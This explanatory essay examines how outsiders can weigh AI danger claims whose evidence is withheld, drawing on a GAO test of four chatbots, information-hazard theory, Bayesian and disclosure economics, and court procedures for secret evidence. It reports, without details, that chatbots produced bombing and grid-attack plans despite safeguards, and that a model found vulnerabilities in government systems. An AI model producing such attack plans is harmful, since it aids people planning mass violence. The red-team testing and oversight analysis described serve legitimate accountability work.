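# How outsiders can weigh AI risk claims backed by withheld evidence

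## When AI danger claims come without their evidence

Governments, AI companies and independent researchers sometimes warn that an AI system could help cause a catastrophe, but withhold the evidence because publishing it might help someone cause it. Everyone else has to decide how far to believe a warning they cannot check. Courts have long dealt with a similar problem when one side of a case may not see some of the evidence, and they have developed procedures for it. Scientific panels and cryptographers have developed other procedures. The question is whether any of these would let someone who doubts an AI danger claim test it properly.

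A recent example is a report on the four most-used chatbots, Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini, released on 18 November 2026 by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), all four produced information in tests that spring that could help someone plan and carry out an attack. Two produced plans for a bombing meant to kill many people, and the other two produced plans for an attack on the electrical grid, each in less than 12 hours. GAO says it used research, surveillance and interviews with experts to verify that the plans were feasible. Mascaro (2026) reported in *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* that Senator Maggie Hassan, who asked for the study, plans hearings on AI risks once she takes over the Senate Homeland Security Committee in January.

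### What a reader of the GAO report can check

A reader can follow the outline of the method. GAO picked the platforms from usage statistics, randomly assigned each one a scenario and a letter from A to D, and published a table of what each produced. Readers can use the table to partly check the report for consistency. GAO writes that every platform gave specifics such as targets, locations and timing, but Platform D's "timing" was a season of the year. GAO also printed the companies' replies in full and disclosed some results that hurt its case. Mascaro reported that investigators who visited the sites found that one plan had roads in the wrong place and that high walls would have made the targets in another hard to see.

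According to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026), GAO redacted specific results and model information to prevent misuse. Readers therefore cannot tell which company's product each letter refers to, or how bad a plan would have to be before GAO stopped calling it viable. GAO evidently considered the plans viable despite the misplaced roads and the walls. Those problems may have been minor, but that is hard to judge without seeing the plans. GAO also worked with experts to choose which parts of the plans it could safely validate, which implies that it left other parts untested, and those may well be the difficult ones.

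It is also unclear how much the chatbots added. In the public summary of GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, the agency concedes that the information "wasn't new" but says that the platforms assembled it within hours, when the same work would otherwise take weeks or months. The case that the chatbots added something rests mostly on that comparison, which requires measuring what people manage without a chatbot. ABC News noted that the investigators ran the experiment once per platform. Those four runs all used chatbots, so they can't provide that measurement.

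Even Anthropic, which makes Claude, said it cannot verify GAO's findings, though it conceded that someone persistent who lies about why they are asking can extract harmful material from a chatbot. Google replied that GAO had tested earlier models. GAO did share findings with the companies on request, but receiving a finding does not mean a company can reproduce it. On balance, the report is decent evidence that chatbots will produce such material, but much weaker evidence about how much the material would help an attacker.

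### Threat models and hazardous information

GAO offers a threat model, which is a step-by-step account of how a harm could come about, including who or what acts, by what means, and what obstacles they must overcome. In this one, a malicious person with little expertise asks a chatbot for help, the chatbot fills the gaps in that person's knowledge, and an attack takes hours to prepare instead of weeks. GAO published that outline but withheld the contents of the middle step.

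GAO withheld the contents because they could help someone cause serious harm. Forum writers call such information an "infohazard", a term that goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His *Information Hazards* (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk arising from the spread of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it, and classifies these risks by what is transferred. A data hazard lies in specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard lies in a general idea that a capable person could work out alone, such as using fission to make a bomb. An attention hazard arises when someone points to a potent possibility that was already public. In these terms, GAO held back the data but accepted some risk from ideas and attention, since anyone can now read which kinds of attack it thought worth testing.

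In this report, the claimant is the party that makes the claim and holds the evidence, whether a government, a company or a researcher. Withheld evidence is whatever the claimant relies on but does not show to doubters. A skeptic is someone who doubts the claim and has not seen that evidence.

### Why claimants withhold

A company may withhold evidence because releasing it would be dangerous, or because it is commercially valuable and a rival could learn from it how the company builds or tests its models. Bostrom lists the second reason separately, as an intellectual property hazard. A government may also have classified the evidence.

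Classification can prevent the public from resolving conflicting accounts of a test, as it has with Mythos, an Anthropic model. In June 2026 an unnamed US official told AP that Mythos had identified vulnerabilities in highly sensitive government computer systems within hours, during tests that Anthropic ran with US intelligence agencies. The official added that this did not mean the model could have exploited them in that time. Senator Mark Warner had told a hearing on June 11 that the tool "broke into almost all of our classified systems", as quoted by Shepparton News, an Australian newspaper. That is a much stronger claim than finding vulnerabilities. Warner may have exaggerated, or the official may have played the result down, and the public has no way to find out which.

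Outsiders usually can't tell which of the three reasons is behind a redaction or a refusal. More than one may apply, since a single test transcript might contain a dangerous recipe, a company's private testing method and a detail from an intelligence agency. Asking the claimant to explain doesn't help much either, because a full explanation of why something is dangerous can reveal the dangerous information itself. Crawford, Adamson and Ladish, writing about biological risk for the effective altruism movement, complained that declaring "Info hazard!" ends discussion by fiat for this reason.

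Claimants choose which reason to give for withholding evidence, and public safety sounds better than commercial advantage. GAO's use of letters in place of platform names is a mild case. Naming the company behind each plan might tell an attacker which product to try, but it would also embarrass the company. GAO's stated purpose of preventing misuse is plausible, and nothing suggests that it was shielding anyone, but a reader could not rule that out. Some evidence is withheld for more ordinary reasons, such as worry about what donors will think or the time it takes to write things up.

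The right remedy depends on why the evidence is withheld. A confidentiality agreement with financial penalties can protect a trade secret reasonably well. If the evidence is classified, a government can give a reviewer a security clearance or declassify the file. If the content itself is dangerous, penalties will not undo an attack, and every additional reader adds some risk, whatever they have signed.

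### The argument over secrecy

Defenders of secrecy argue that a claimant who withholds a mechanism now can still publish it later, but can't take it back once it is public. Bostrom gives reasons to think that even modest disclosures can hurt. An adversary has to search through countless ways of doing harm to find one that works, so a defender who names the most potent ones shortens the search. This is also the reply to the objection that the facts are already in textbooks, because a fact can be harmless among thousands of others until someone credible singles it out.

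Bostrom's paper catalogues the hazards of sharing information but does not weigh them against the benefits of openness. He also warns that clumsy suppression often backfires, since an adversary who notices the concealment may infer that the idea is valuable. His example is *Spycatcher*, a "rather dull" book that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

Critics object mostly to arguments for new laws that rest on secret evidence. The forum essay *Propaganda or Science* checks every citation on biological risk in a policy paper that called for banning powerful open-source language models, which anyone can download and run. The essay argues that none of the citations gave good evidence for the paper's conclusion. The best of them relied on Anthropic's statements about data that nobody outside the company could see, and the rest traced back to a single experiment without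 a control group. The essay concerns a much earlier generation of models, so its verdict on the risk itself may be out of date, but its complaint about the form of the evidence has aged better.

In the discussion beneath the essay, one critic argued that an organisation that wants laws passed on secret grounds should make the reasoning it does show unusually easy to follow and state what evidence would prove it wrong. The critic added that it should be beyond reproach on funding and bias, and should invite trusted opponents to work through the question with it and pay them for their time. A defender replied that security law often rests on private information, as with laws on spying or nuclear secrets. Another participant countered that people in power can generally find secret information to support a law they already want, and cited the claim that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction.

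The nuclear precedent seems weaker than it looks, because elected legislators can oversee an intelligence agency in secret, but nobody oversees a private research group that way. The same defender made a better point, that only the first of the four steps in the argument for regulating open models depended on anything hazardous. The steps were roughly that unguarded models will soon be able to give real help to an attacker, that developers can train a finished model to refuse, that anyone who downloads an open model can remove that training, and that making developers liable for misuse would encourage better safeguards and more careful release. If the defender is right, a claimant can argue most of the case in public and withhold evidence only for the first step, which is much of what the critics were asking for.

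Claimants have sometimes refused to share their evidence even with government officials. The philosopher Thorstad (2023) argues in his essay series *Exaggerating the risks* that many effective altruists overestimate existential risk. He describes asking senior figures in the movement, including people who work in biosecurity, what exactly the biological danger was. They told him that the details were an information hazard. He suggested that they take their concerns to a leading government health agency, or even the CIA, for independent evaluation, and they refused. They may have feared leaks or what a state might do with the idea. Still, outsiders have very little basis for judging a claim when its holders won't show the evidence to a skeptic or a neutral official.

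Some people in biosecurity have similar worries about their own field. Senior staff disagree over what counts as hazardous, junior staff defer to them without learning the reasons, and policy advisers ask for expensive measures they cannot fully explain. Secrecy also lets honest mistakes persist, because a researcher who misreads an alarming example and keeps it secret out of caution will probably go on being wrong.

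### The parallel with courts

Courts face the same conflict when, for example, a government wants to deport someone as a security risk but will not show that person the intelligence behind the decision. Some courts let the judge read the file alone. Some bring in a special advocate, a security-cleared lawyer who sees the file and argues for the excluded person, or order the government to provide a gist, which is a summary of the withheld evidence. These measures work best when the secret is a source or a method, such as the name of an informant or the existence of a phone tap. The government can then state its allegation, such as that the person met a certain man in a certain town, and hide only how it knows. With a threat model, the allegation may be harder to separate from the secret. The allegation is that a particular sequence of steps would lead to disaster, and those steps may be too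 dangerous to publish. A gist with enough detail for one biologist to refute the claim may also help another carry out the steps.

### Five tests for any procedure

If a claimant lets someone review the withheld evidence, much depends on whether the reviewer has a motive to find faults. GAO consulted experts, including a bomb squad commander, to establish whether the plans were viable. Trying to show that the plans would fail is a different task, and someone who would gain by refuting the argument will usually examine its weak steps more closely.

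The reviewer also needs to be able to draw on outside knowledge. GAO's investigators learned of the misplaced roads and the high walls by going to look, and a careful reader with only the text would probably have missed both. A reviewer who is allowed to read a file in a locked room, but not to call a colleague or run an experiment, can catch contradictions within the file and little else.

Outsiders can check whether the reviewer is free to publish disagreement. If not, the public cannot tell from the reviewer's silence whether the reviewer found the evidence convincing or poor. GAO handled this well with the companies by printing, alongside the findings, Anthropic's statement that the company could not verify them.

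Sharing withheld evidence so that it can be checked also means that more people learn about the hazard. Simply counting those people overstates the added risk, since a bomb squad commander who reads a bomb plot presumably learns little. But limiting who sees the evidence conflicts with the other tests, because consulting colleagues spreads the information further, and the most determined skeptic may be the person the claimant least wants to tell.

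Finally, it matters whether anyone can compel the claimant to produce the whole file. A claimant who chooses the documents can leave out the unflattering ones, and even a hostile, expert and outspoken reviewer won't find what is missing. An exchange in the summer of 2026 shows how little a request can achieve, although it concerned a claim that a system was safe. On August 10, members of Congress wrote to Anthropic about several cybersecurity incidents involving its models and asked for the logs. The company replied two weeks later without providing them, but assured the members that the safeguards on its released products would have prevented the behaviour. Representative Greg Casar (2026) wrote back on September 2 that this was an assertion "no one outside Anthropic can evaluate while you withhold the logs". Anthropic had by then agreed to an independent review by METR, which evaluates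 AI models, but Casar responded to the missing logs by setting a new deadline.

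## How far a claim should move you when its evidence is hidden

Members of Congress can set a deadline for a company to hand over its logs, but most skeptics have only the claimant's statement that it holds evidence. They can learn something from that statement without treating it as the evidence itself.

### What a warning is worth

Suppose a company announces that it has private evidence that its model could help someone start a pandemic. A skeptic can ask how likely the company would be to announce this if the danger were real, and how likely if it were not. The first probability divided by the second is the likelihood ratio, and Bayes' theorem uses it to turn the skeptic's earlier odds into new ones:

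posterior odds = prior odds × P(they say it, if the danger is real) ÷ P(they say it, if it is not)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the skeptic gives the danger a 5% probability, which is odds of 1 to 19. The skeptic also thinks the company would issue a warning with probability 0.8 if the danger were real and 0.4 if it were not. A warning is then twice as likely if the danger is real, so hearing one doubles the odds to 2 to 19. The probability rises to about 9.5%, which still leaves the danger improbable.

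This calculation doesn't use the contents of the file. A company could put out the same press release whether it had run a damning experiment or misread a graph. The number that matters most is the 0.4, the chance that the company would say this with no real danger behind it, perhaps because it made a mistake or wants its product to sound powerful. If the skeptic thinks that chance is only 0.1, the same warning raises the estimate to about 30%. If it is 0.8, the warning shouldn't move the skeptic at all. The chance that the company would speak up about a real danger matters less here, since raising it to 1 gives a ratio of only 2.5.

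Admissions against interest, such as Anthropic's concession in its reply to GAO, deserve extra weight. A company that sells chatbots has little reason to say falsely that a determined liar can misuse them, but a competitor might.

The calculation also applies when the company says nothing. With the numbers above, the probability of silence is 0.2 if the danger is real and 0.6 if it is not, so silence lowers the estimate from 5% to about 1.7%. A skeptic who raises their estimate after a warning also has to lower it when the same company had the chance to warn and did not.

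Now suppose the company lets a reviewer see the file. A friendly reviewer, who tends to agree with the company anyway, would endorse the claim with probability 0.9 if the danger is real and 0.6 if it is not. A hostile reviewer, who would enjoy refuting it, would endorse it with probability 0.7 if it is real and 0.1 if it is not. Starting from the 9.5% that the warning produced, the four possible verdicts lead to very different places:

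| Reviewer's verdict | Probability if the danger is real | Probability if it is not | Likelihood ratio | Skeptic's new estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Friendly reviewer agrees | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 14% |
| Hostile reviewer agrees | 0.7 | 0.1 | 7 | 42% |
| Friendly reviewer disagrees | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 2.6% |
| Hostile reviewer disagrees | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.33 | 3.4% |

The hostile reviewer would wrongly reject a real danger 30% of the time, more often than the friendly one would. The hostile reviewer's agreement is still far stronger evidence, because that reviewer would very rarely endorse a danger that isn't real.

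The table assumes that the reviewer's errors are independent of the claimant's. If both rely on the same faulty laboratory result, even a hostile reviewer may well endorse the false claim. If such a reviewer endorsed false claims half the time instead of a tenth of the time, the ratio would drop from 7 to 1.4. The reviewer's agreement would then raise the skeptic's confidence to only about 13%, slightly less than the friendly reviewer's agreement did.

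It also assumes that the public would have heard about a disagreement. The company could quietly consult three hostile reviewers, who err independently of one another, and announce only that "an independent critic" has endorsed its findings. The probability that at least one reviewer agrees is 0.97 if the danger is real and 0.27 if it is not, a ratio of about 3.6. A skeptic who knew what had happened would therefore raise their estimate of the probability that the danger is real to only 27%, rather than the 42% they would reach without knowing.

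### Why silence can be bad news

Some critics go further and treat the secrecy itself as a sign that the evidence is poor. Economists have worked out when that inference holds. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller whose box could hold from 0 to 100 apples. The seller knows the number and may say as little as he likes, but may not lie. If he says "at least six", a buyer should conclude that there are exactly six, because with seven he would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If he says nothing, the buyer should conclude that the box is empty. The seller can foresee this, so he states the true number.

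Smith's Stanford lecture notes, *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, show the same process step by step with students' grades. Suppose grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0, and at first only students with 3.8 or more reveal theirs. The silent students then average 2.9, so everyone above 2.9 would rather reveal their average than have people assume it is 2.9. Once they do, the remaining silent students average 2.45, and everyone above 2.45 has a reason to reveal theirs. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only the worst student has nothing to gain by it.

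Milgrom (1981) proved a similar result in *Good News and Bad News* for what he called a persuasion game, which he thought could also model regulatory decisions and courtroom battles. A salesman has several pieces of data about a product and may conceal any of them, but may not misreport them. In equilibrium the buyer adopts "extreme skepticism" and assumes that whatever the salesman withholds is unfavourable, so the salesman's best response is to disclose everything.

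Milgrom's second version, in which the buyer has time to take in only a few items, is closer to a public briefing. The salesman shows the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that each of the others is no better than the weakest one shown. The American case for invading Iraq shows why that assumption is sensible. In 2003, after a former diplomat attacked its claims about Iraqi weapons, the Bush administration declassified eight pages of key judgments from a secret intelligence estimate. The public could not see the rest until 2004, well into the war, and then only with heavy redactions. Nobody found weapons of mass destruction. A reader who followed Milgrom's rule in 2003 would have assumed that the rest of the estimate was no stronger than the eight pages.

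Both results would let skeptics dismiss any claimant who withholds evidence for an AI threat model only if disclosure is free, others can verify what the claimant discloses, and the audience knows the claimant has something to disclose. Milgrom is explicit about the last condition, since in his model the buyer can even verify a statement such as "I have reported everything I know".

### When disclosure is costly or there is nothing to disclose

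Robert Verrecchia, an accounting scholar, added a fixed cost of disclosure to the model in 1983. In Smith's version, someone discloses only if the gain in other people's opinion exceeds the cost, so there is a threshold T below which people stay silent. It satisfies

T − c = the average of everyone below T

where c is the cost. In the grades example, suppose that revealing a grade costs a student the equivalent of 0.3 grade points. The threshold works out at 2.6 and the silent students average 2.3. Silence is still bad news, though less damning than before. If the cost reaches a full point, nobody discloses, the silent students average 3.0 like everyone else, and an observer learns nothing from silence.

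Publishing hazardous information can do enormous harm, so a skeptic may learn very little from a refusal to publish. In Verrecchia's model, however, the discloser bears the cost of disclosure, whereas the victims of a published attack plan would mostly be strangers. The prospect of harming them restrains a claimant only as far as the claimant cares about them or expects blame. A skeptic therefore has to judge the claimant's motives as well as the danger of the material.

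A fixed cost also seems wrong for threat models, because a plan that would work is more dangerous to publish than one that would fail. Smith mentions a 1990 model by Alfred Wagenhofer in which good news can prompt another party to do something that hurts the firm. In some of its equilibria, the firm discloses moderately good news but hides the best and the worst. If attackers are that other party, a claimant with a mildly worrying result publishes it, while claimants with worthless or terrifying results say they can't share the details. An outsider can't tell from the refusal which of those two kinds of result a claimant has.

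The precision of the evidence also matters. *Discretionary Disclosure* (Richarson, 2001) summarises a later result of Verrecchia's, that people with more precise information disclose more readily because withholding it hurts them more. So silence from a company known to have run a large controlled trial should worry a skeptic more than silence from one that has only interviewed a few experts.

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers keep quiet even about information whose release would not affect the firm's future earnings. One of his answers is that investors can't tell whether a manager has any information to release, so a manager with bad news can pass for one who knows nothing. In the grades example, if half the students have no transcript yet and can't prove it, Smith's equation gives a threshold of about 2.83, which is also the grade an observer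 should expect of a silent student. The average for all students is 3.0, so a student loses little by staying silent. If only a tenth of the students lack transcripts, the threshold falls to about 2.48. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes the same effect with a seller whose quality test is occasionally inconclusive. The seller announces good results, keeps quiet about bad ones, and lets buyers think the test may have failed.

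Dye's result applies well to a company that has said nothing about whether its model could help build a weapon, because the company may never have tested for that. It applies less well when a claimant has already announced that it has evidence. If that claimant turns out to have none, the announcement was false or badly mistaken, but the danger could still be real. A skeptic would then disregard the warning and return to the original 5%, going lower only if the claimant had searched hard enough that it ought to have found something.

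The cost model roughly predicts only some of what real firms do. Smith cites studies finding that companies often redact contracts they must file with the American securities regulator, even though everyone knows they have the full text. But managers also volunteer bad news more often than the standard models can explain. Smith suggests they may fear lawsuits or want a reputation for being forthcoming.

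### When a refusal should count against the claimant

Courts reached a version of Grossman's conclusion long before economists did. In the 1722 English case *Armory v Delamirie*, a chimney sweep's boy took a jewel he had found to a goldsmith's shop, where the apprentice removed the stones and refused to return them. The court told the jury to assume the stones were of the finest quality unless the goldsmith produced them and showed otherwise. Modern courts call this an adverse inference. When a party controls relevant evidence and fails to produce it without a good excuse, a judge or jury may infer that the evidence would have hurt that party's case.

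The legal conditions for an adverse inference, that a party controls the evidence and has no excuse for withholding it, match the economics fairly well. Control rules out Dye's case, where the person may have no evidence, and the lack of an excuse rules out Verrecchia's, where disclosure is expensive. Courts generally draw no adverse inference when a party has a valid legal privilege to withhold a document, such as a lawyer's confidential advice. However, a judge decides whether the privilege is valid, and a party that relies on it usually can't also use the document to prove its case. A claimant in a public debate about AI faces neither restriction, so it can declare its own evidence too dangerous to show and still ask everyone to act on it.

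A skeptic should therefore usually infer little from a refusal to publish a dangerous method, and more from a refusal to show it to a trustworthy person in confidence. Confidential review is much less risky than publication, and a claimant with strong evidence has a lot to gain from it. Suppose a claimant would refuse such a review with probability 0.3 if the danger is real and 0.6 if it is not. The refusal then has a likelihood ratio of one half, which exactly cancels the effect of the original warning and returns the skeptic to the initial 5%.

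On this view, the people whom Thorstad questioned about biological risk weakened their case somewhat, more by refusing to take the details to a health agency than by declining to tell a philosopher. Fear of leaks could excuse them, so the inference is not conclusive. In Casar's dispute with Anthropic, the company plainly controls the logs, and giving them to members of Congress in confidence would probably have harmed it less than publishing them. Its agreement to METR's review counts in its favor. A fairly mild adverse inference seems fair there, and it concerns the company's assurance about its safeguards.

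A refusal to share evidence counts against a claim only if the claimant had a real opportunity to share it securely. If nobody has offered a secure way to review the evidence, or if the only available reviewer would publish everything, outsiders can infer little about the evidence from a refusal.

### How people react to secrecy in practice

The theory describes what a careful skeptic should infer, but ordinary readers often seem to do the reverse and trust information more when they think it is secret. Travers, Van Boven and Judd found this in three experiments about American foreign policy (*The Secrecy Heuristic*, 2014).

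In one experiment, 97 Americans recruited online played State Department advisers and judged whether the United States should support each of four foreign politicians. Everyone read one good fact and one bad fact about each politician. The researchers told some participants that the bad fact had been classified and the good one had been public, and told the others the opposite. According to *how secrecy can distort data* (2013), an article about the research, participants gave the politicians an average of 2.53 on a five-point scale when the bad fact was the secret one, and 3.01 when the good fact was.

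The second experiment used two real policy papers from 1995 on whether to stop Belarus from selling fighter jets to Peru. According to the Lowy Institute, the State Department's paper supported intervention and the National Security Council's opposed it. Fifty-six students read both papers, with only one marked as formerly secret. They rated the Council's paper 8 out of 11 on average when they thought it had been secret, and 6.89 when they thought it had always been public.

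In the third study, participants read a 1978 memo from the Council about selling jets to Taiwan. The researchers reported in The New York Times (*Do You Wanna Know a Secret*) that people who believed the memo had been secret thought it was more accurate and useful, and that the Council's decisions based on it were wiser.

Some of this trust could be sensible. Officials may write more frankly in secret, and a classified fact may come from a source that journalists don't have. Those reasons would justify trusting a bare factual statement, like those in the first experiment, a bit more. They explain less well why students who could read the whole argument thought it was better when it carried a stamp. The samples in the first two experiments were small, and all the participants whose recruitment the article describes were students or people hired online, so ministers and legislators may not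 react as strongly.

Later work is mixed. *Algorithm Perception When Using Threat Intelligence in Vulnerability Risk Assessment* summarises two studies of people closer to intelligence work. Pedersen and Jansen gave invented scenarios to intelligence students and professionals, who put more weight on secret information than on public information, but the difference disappeared when the problems were simpler. Mandel, Irwin and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-informational cue inconsistency and judgment of information accuracy*, tested professional analysts who saw only labels describing the information, and found no such effect. That result is relevant here because someone who hears that a company has secret evidence also sees only a label. But professional analysts handle classified material every day, so the label probably impresses them less than it would the public.

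Visible gaps in a document can have the opposite effect. Dartmouth (2016) described an experiment in which people read official documents about a plane crash. Some saw the plain text, and others saw the same text with black bars added, so that it looked redacted although nothing was missing. Those who saw the bars were more likely to believe in a conspiracy, and the bars reduced or eliminated the documents' ability to correct such beliefs. The researchers found the same thing when they repeated the study.

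Stamping a document secret raises trust in it while redacting it lowers trust, possibly because readers can see everything in a declassified memo, whereas redactions remind them that an official has decided what they may read. *Unnamed but Reassuring* (2024) argues, from two national survey experiments, that selective leaks from unnamed officials can increase public support for military force because people infer that the policy will succeed. Someone who hints at secret evidence may thus persuade more people than someone who publishes a heavily redacted report, even though the report gives skeptics more to check.

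### Does secrecy breed false alarms?

Some readers trust secret evidence too much. Secrecy may also lead researchers to make more false claims, and some people within AI safety have turned against strict secrecy norms for that reason.

They argue that secrecy shields mistakes from critics. A researcher who thinks an idea is dangerous often doesn't test it. A long literature search also seems pointless for an idea the researcher won't pursue, so they may never learn that someone tried it years ago and failed. Failed attempts are hard to publish anyway, so an idea that looks new may be one that several doctoral students have already abandoned. The claim also brings prestige, because it makes the researcher look both clever enough to find something powerful and responsible enough to hide it. Exaggerating carries no penalty, since nobody can expose it. One researcher with experience of these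 secrecy norms reports hearing of supposedly dangerous ideas and discovering, once told what they were, that they had been in the public literature for years with mixed results.

Applied to the earlier example, the argument is that 0.4 is too low a probability for claimants of this kind announcing a hazard when there isn't one. If the probability is 0.7, the likelihood ratio falls to about 1.14 and the warning moves the skeptic only from 5% to 5.7%.

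The mechanism is plausible, but the evidence for it is largely anecdotal, and nobody has counted how many secret hazard claims turn out to be wrong. The anecdotes may also be unrepresentative, because people more freely share the ideas that worry them least. Most concern techniques for making AI more capable, which engineers can test on a computer, and threat models for attacks may differ. A scientist who keeps a result secret also gives up the credit for publishing it. The argument is strongest against a lone researcher with an untested idea and much weaker against GAO, which sought feedback.

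A defender of secrecy can answer that a claimant's public record partly replaces the missing feedback. In software security, for example, researchers often keep a flaw secret until the manufacturer has fixed it and then publish the details, so outsiders eventually learn whether the early warnings were sound. A group's history of such warnings gives outsiders some evidence of how often it raises false alarms, and the group has had the chance to learn from its mistakes.

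A skeptic who uses a group's record to judge its next secret claim also needs to consider how likely that claim was to begin with. Suppose that eight out of ten of the group's earlier secret claims proved correct, but that they concerned ordinary software flaws, which are common. If half of all such suspicions are right to begin with, that record implies a likelihood ratio of 4. Applied to a catastrophe that the skeptic thought 5% likely, the same ratio gives a probability of about 17%, not 80%. Even that figure assumes that the group is as reliable about catastrophes as about software, which is doubtful because the claims that outsiders eventually get to check are mostly the less dangerous ones.

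A record helps most if it includes results the claimant would rather have hidden. Smith's point about reputation suggests that someone who regularly publishes bad news about their own work earns more trust when they stay silent. A claimant can also make the record harder to edit later by publishing a hash commitment, a short code computed from a secret document. Outsiders can use the code to check that the document hasn't been changed, but only once the claimant releases it.

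## When only the judge sees the evidence

Courts can seldom wait for a claimant to release secret evidence before they rule. One simple way to handle it is to exclude the evidence, so that neither side may use it. Another is for the judge to read it while one side is absent.

### Leaving the secret out

British courts exclude secrets under public interest immunity, which lets a minister or the police withhold relevant evidence if disclosing it would harm the public. *Justice and Security in the United Kingdom* (Tomkins, 2014) traces the modern rule to *Duncan v Cammell Laird*, a wartime case about a submarine that flooded and sank during tests, killing 99 men. Their relatives sued the manufacturer over the design. The Admiralty certified that the plans had to stay secret, and in 1942 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that judges could not question such a certificate.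 The relatives continued the suit without the plans and lost.

The Lords abandoned that position in 1968. Since then a judge has been able to read the disputed document privately and decide whether disclosing it would do more harm than withholding it. Under the current procedure, the authority first asks whether the document is relevant and whether releasing it could realistically do serious damage to national security or to something else of comparable public importance. If so, the authority weighs that damage against the public interest in disclosure. If it still favours secrecy, it sends the court a certificate. The judge makes the final decision and considers whether a compromise, such as a redacted copy, would be enough.

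Until 1996, ministers could claim immunity for a whole class of documents, even when a particular document was harmless. Lord Reid, one of the judges in the 1968 case, defended this for Cabinet minutes because releasing them might "create or fan ill-informed or captious public or political criticism". He was openly admitting that governments also use secrecy to avoid embarrassment.

A judge who reads withheld evidence privately can expose a bad claim of secrecy. In 1992 three executives of Matrix Churchill, an engineering firm, stood trial for misleading the government about machine tools they had exported to Iraq. Their defence was that the government had known what the machines were for. Ministers signed immunity certificates to withhold documents that bore on this, but the judge read the documents and ordered disclosure, and the trial collapsed. The defence had already told him what it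 hoped the documents would show, which is help that a lone reader often lacks.

Nobody can say how typical that was. According to Tomkins, the government appears to keep no central record of how often ministers claim immunity, and cases mostly become known when something goes wrong.

When a British judge upholds an immunity claim, the government cannot rely on the withheld document either. That matters little to a government defending itself against a lawsuit, and may even help it, but it is a serious problem for a government that wants to deport somebody and has little other evidence. Someone who uses a private AI threat model to argue for a new law is in a similar position to the government in the deportation case. If legislators followed the British rule, they would judge the claim on the public evidence alone. That is fair to skeptics, but it could leave a real danger unaddressed if the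 public evidence is thin.

The American equivalent, the state secrets privilege, protects secrets more strongly. Once a judge accepts that military secrets are at stake, the other side cannot get the evidence, however much it needs it. If the case cannot go on without the secret, the judge dismisses the case. In 2007 an appeals court used this rule to throw out a suit by Khaled El-Masri, a German citizen who said that the CIA had abducted and abused him. Tomkins thinks that British and European courts would probably have let several such claims go further.

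### The accident report in Reynolds

The privilege took its modern form in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). In October 1948 a B-29 bomber caught fire and crashed near Waycross, Georgia, while testing secret electronic equipment. Nine of the thirteen people aboard died, and the widows of three civilian engineers sued the government. They asked for the Air Force's accident report and the statements of the surviving crew. The Air Force refused, saying that releasing them would hamper national security and the development of secret equipment.

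The trial judge asked to read the documents alone. When the government refused even that, he treated negligence as proved. The Supreme Court reversed him by six votes to three, without reading the report. It held that a judge should not insist on reading the documents, even in private, if the circumstances show a reasonable danger of exposing military secrets. The Court also thought the widows had less need of the report because the government had offered to let the surviving crew testify. The widows later settled for less than the trial judge had awarded them.

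In 2000 Judith Loether, the daughter of one of the engineers, found the declassified report through the internet. The report said the Air Force had not fitted heat shields that its own technical orders required to reduce the risk of engine fires, and it said very little about the secret equipment. The families concluded that the Air Force had misled the Supreme Court to hide its negligence, and asked the courts to reopen the case.

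The courts refused. In 2005 a federal appeals court held that the Air Force's statements could be read as truthful, because the officials might have meant that the report would reveal how the B-29 worked, not that it described the equipment under test. A lower court had already accepted that technical details of the bomber and its faults could have helped an enemy in the early Cold War. The families also had to prove deliberate fraud, which is much harder than showing that the secrecy claim was weak.

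Both accounts could be partly right, since a report can reveal something about a bomber and also embarrass the Air Force. A judge in 1953 might have misjudged what Soviet engineers would find useful, but could easily have noticed the passage about the heat shields and asked whether the Air Force could release it. Because no judge read the report, nobody outside the government could separate the embarrassing parts from the dangerous ones for half a century. The case is a good reason to have someone else read a claimant's file instead of relying on the claimant's description of it.

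### Letting the judge read alone

A judge who reads the file still hears from only one side. The duty of candour is meant to make up for the other side's absence by requiring the party that is present to tell the court everything relevant, including what hurts its own case.

American surveillance warrants show how that can fail. When the FBI wants to monitor a suspected spy or terrorist, it applies to a special court that meets in secret, and the target almost never learns of the application. An FBI agent must keep a file with a document supporting every factual statement in the application. In December 2019, the Justice Department's inspector general reported 17 significant errors or omissions in the FBI's applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's first presidential campaign. The FBI had left out facts that weakened its case, and judges approved the surveillance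 four times.

The inspector general then examined whether the problem was more widespread. In March 2020 he reported on 29 applications, which his staff had selected from more than 700 that eight field offices had submitted over five years. For four of the 29, the FBI could not find the supporting file. His staff compared the other 25 with their files and found apparent errors or unsupported facts in every one, an average of about 20 per application.

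Those figures are good evidence that the FBI's internal checks were poor and that a judge who sees only the finished application will miss many mistakes. They are much weaker evidence that the FBI was watching the wrong people. An apparent error could be a wrong date, or a true statement whose supporting document was missing from the file. The Justice Department and the FBI reviewed all 29 applications and counted 209 errors, but judged only four to be material, meaning that they could have influenced the court's decision. They were reviewing their own work, so the true number of serious errors may be higher. The auditors also didn't pick the applications at random, so the result doesn't give an error rate for all such applications, and they had no comparison group of applications that an opponent had been able to contest.

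In *Lifting the Veil of Secrecy* (2012), the legal scholar Shiri Krebs examined judges' decisions rather than the quality of the evidence they read. She studied 322 cases from 2000 to 2010 in which Israel's Supreme Court reviewed administrative detention (holding someone without trial to prevent future harm). The judges read the secret intelligence without the detainee or the detainee's lawyer present. None of the cases ended in a release order.

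How bad that record is depends on how many of the detentions were unjustified. If one in ten was, or about 32, a court that released none of those people probably catches fewer than a tenth of unjustified detentions. It would then be at most about 1.1 times as likely to approve a justified detention as an unjustified one. If a reader as reliable as that court endorsed the AI company's warning in the earlier example, the skeptic's estimate should rise from 9.5% to only about 10.4%. But if just one detention in a thousand was unjustified, there were probably none among the 322, and a perfect court would have had the same record.

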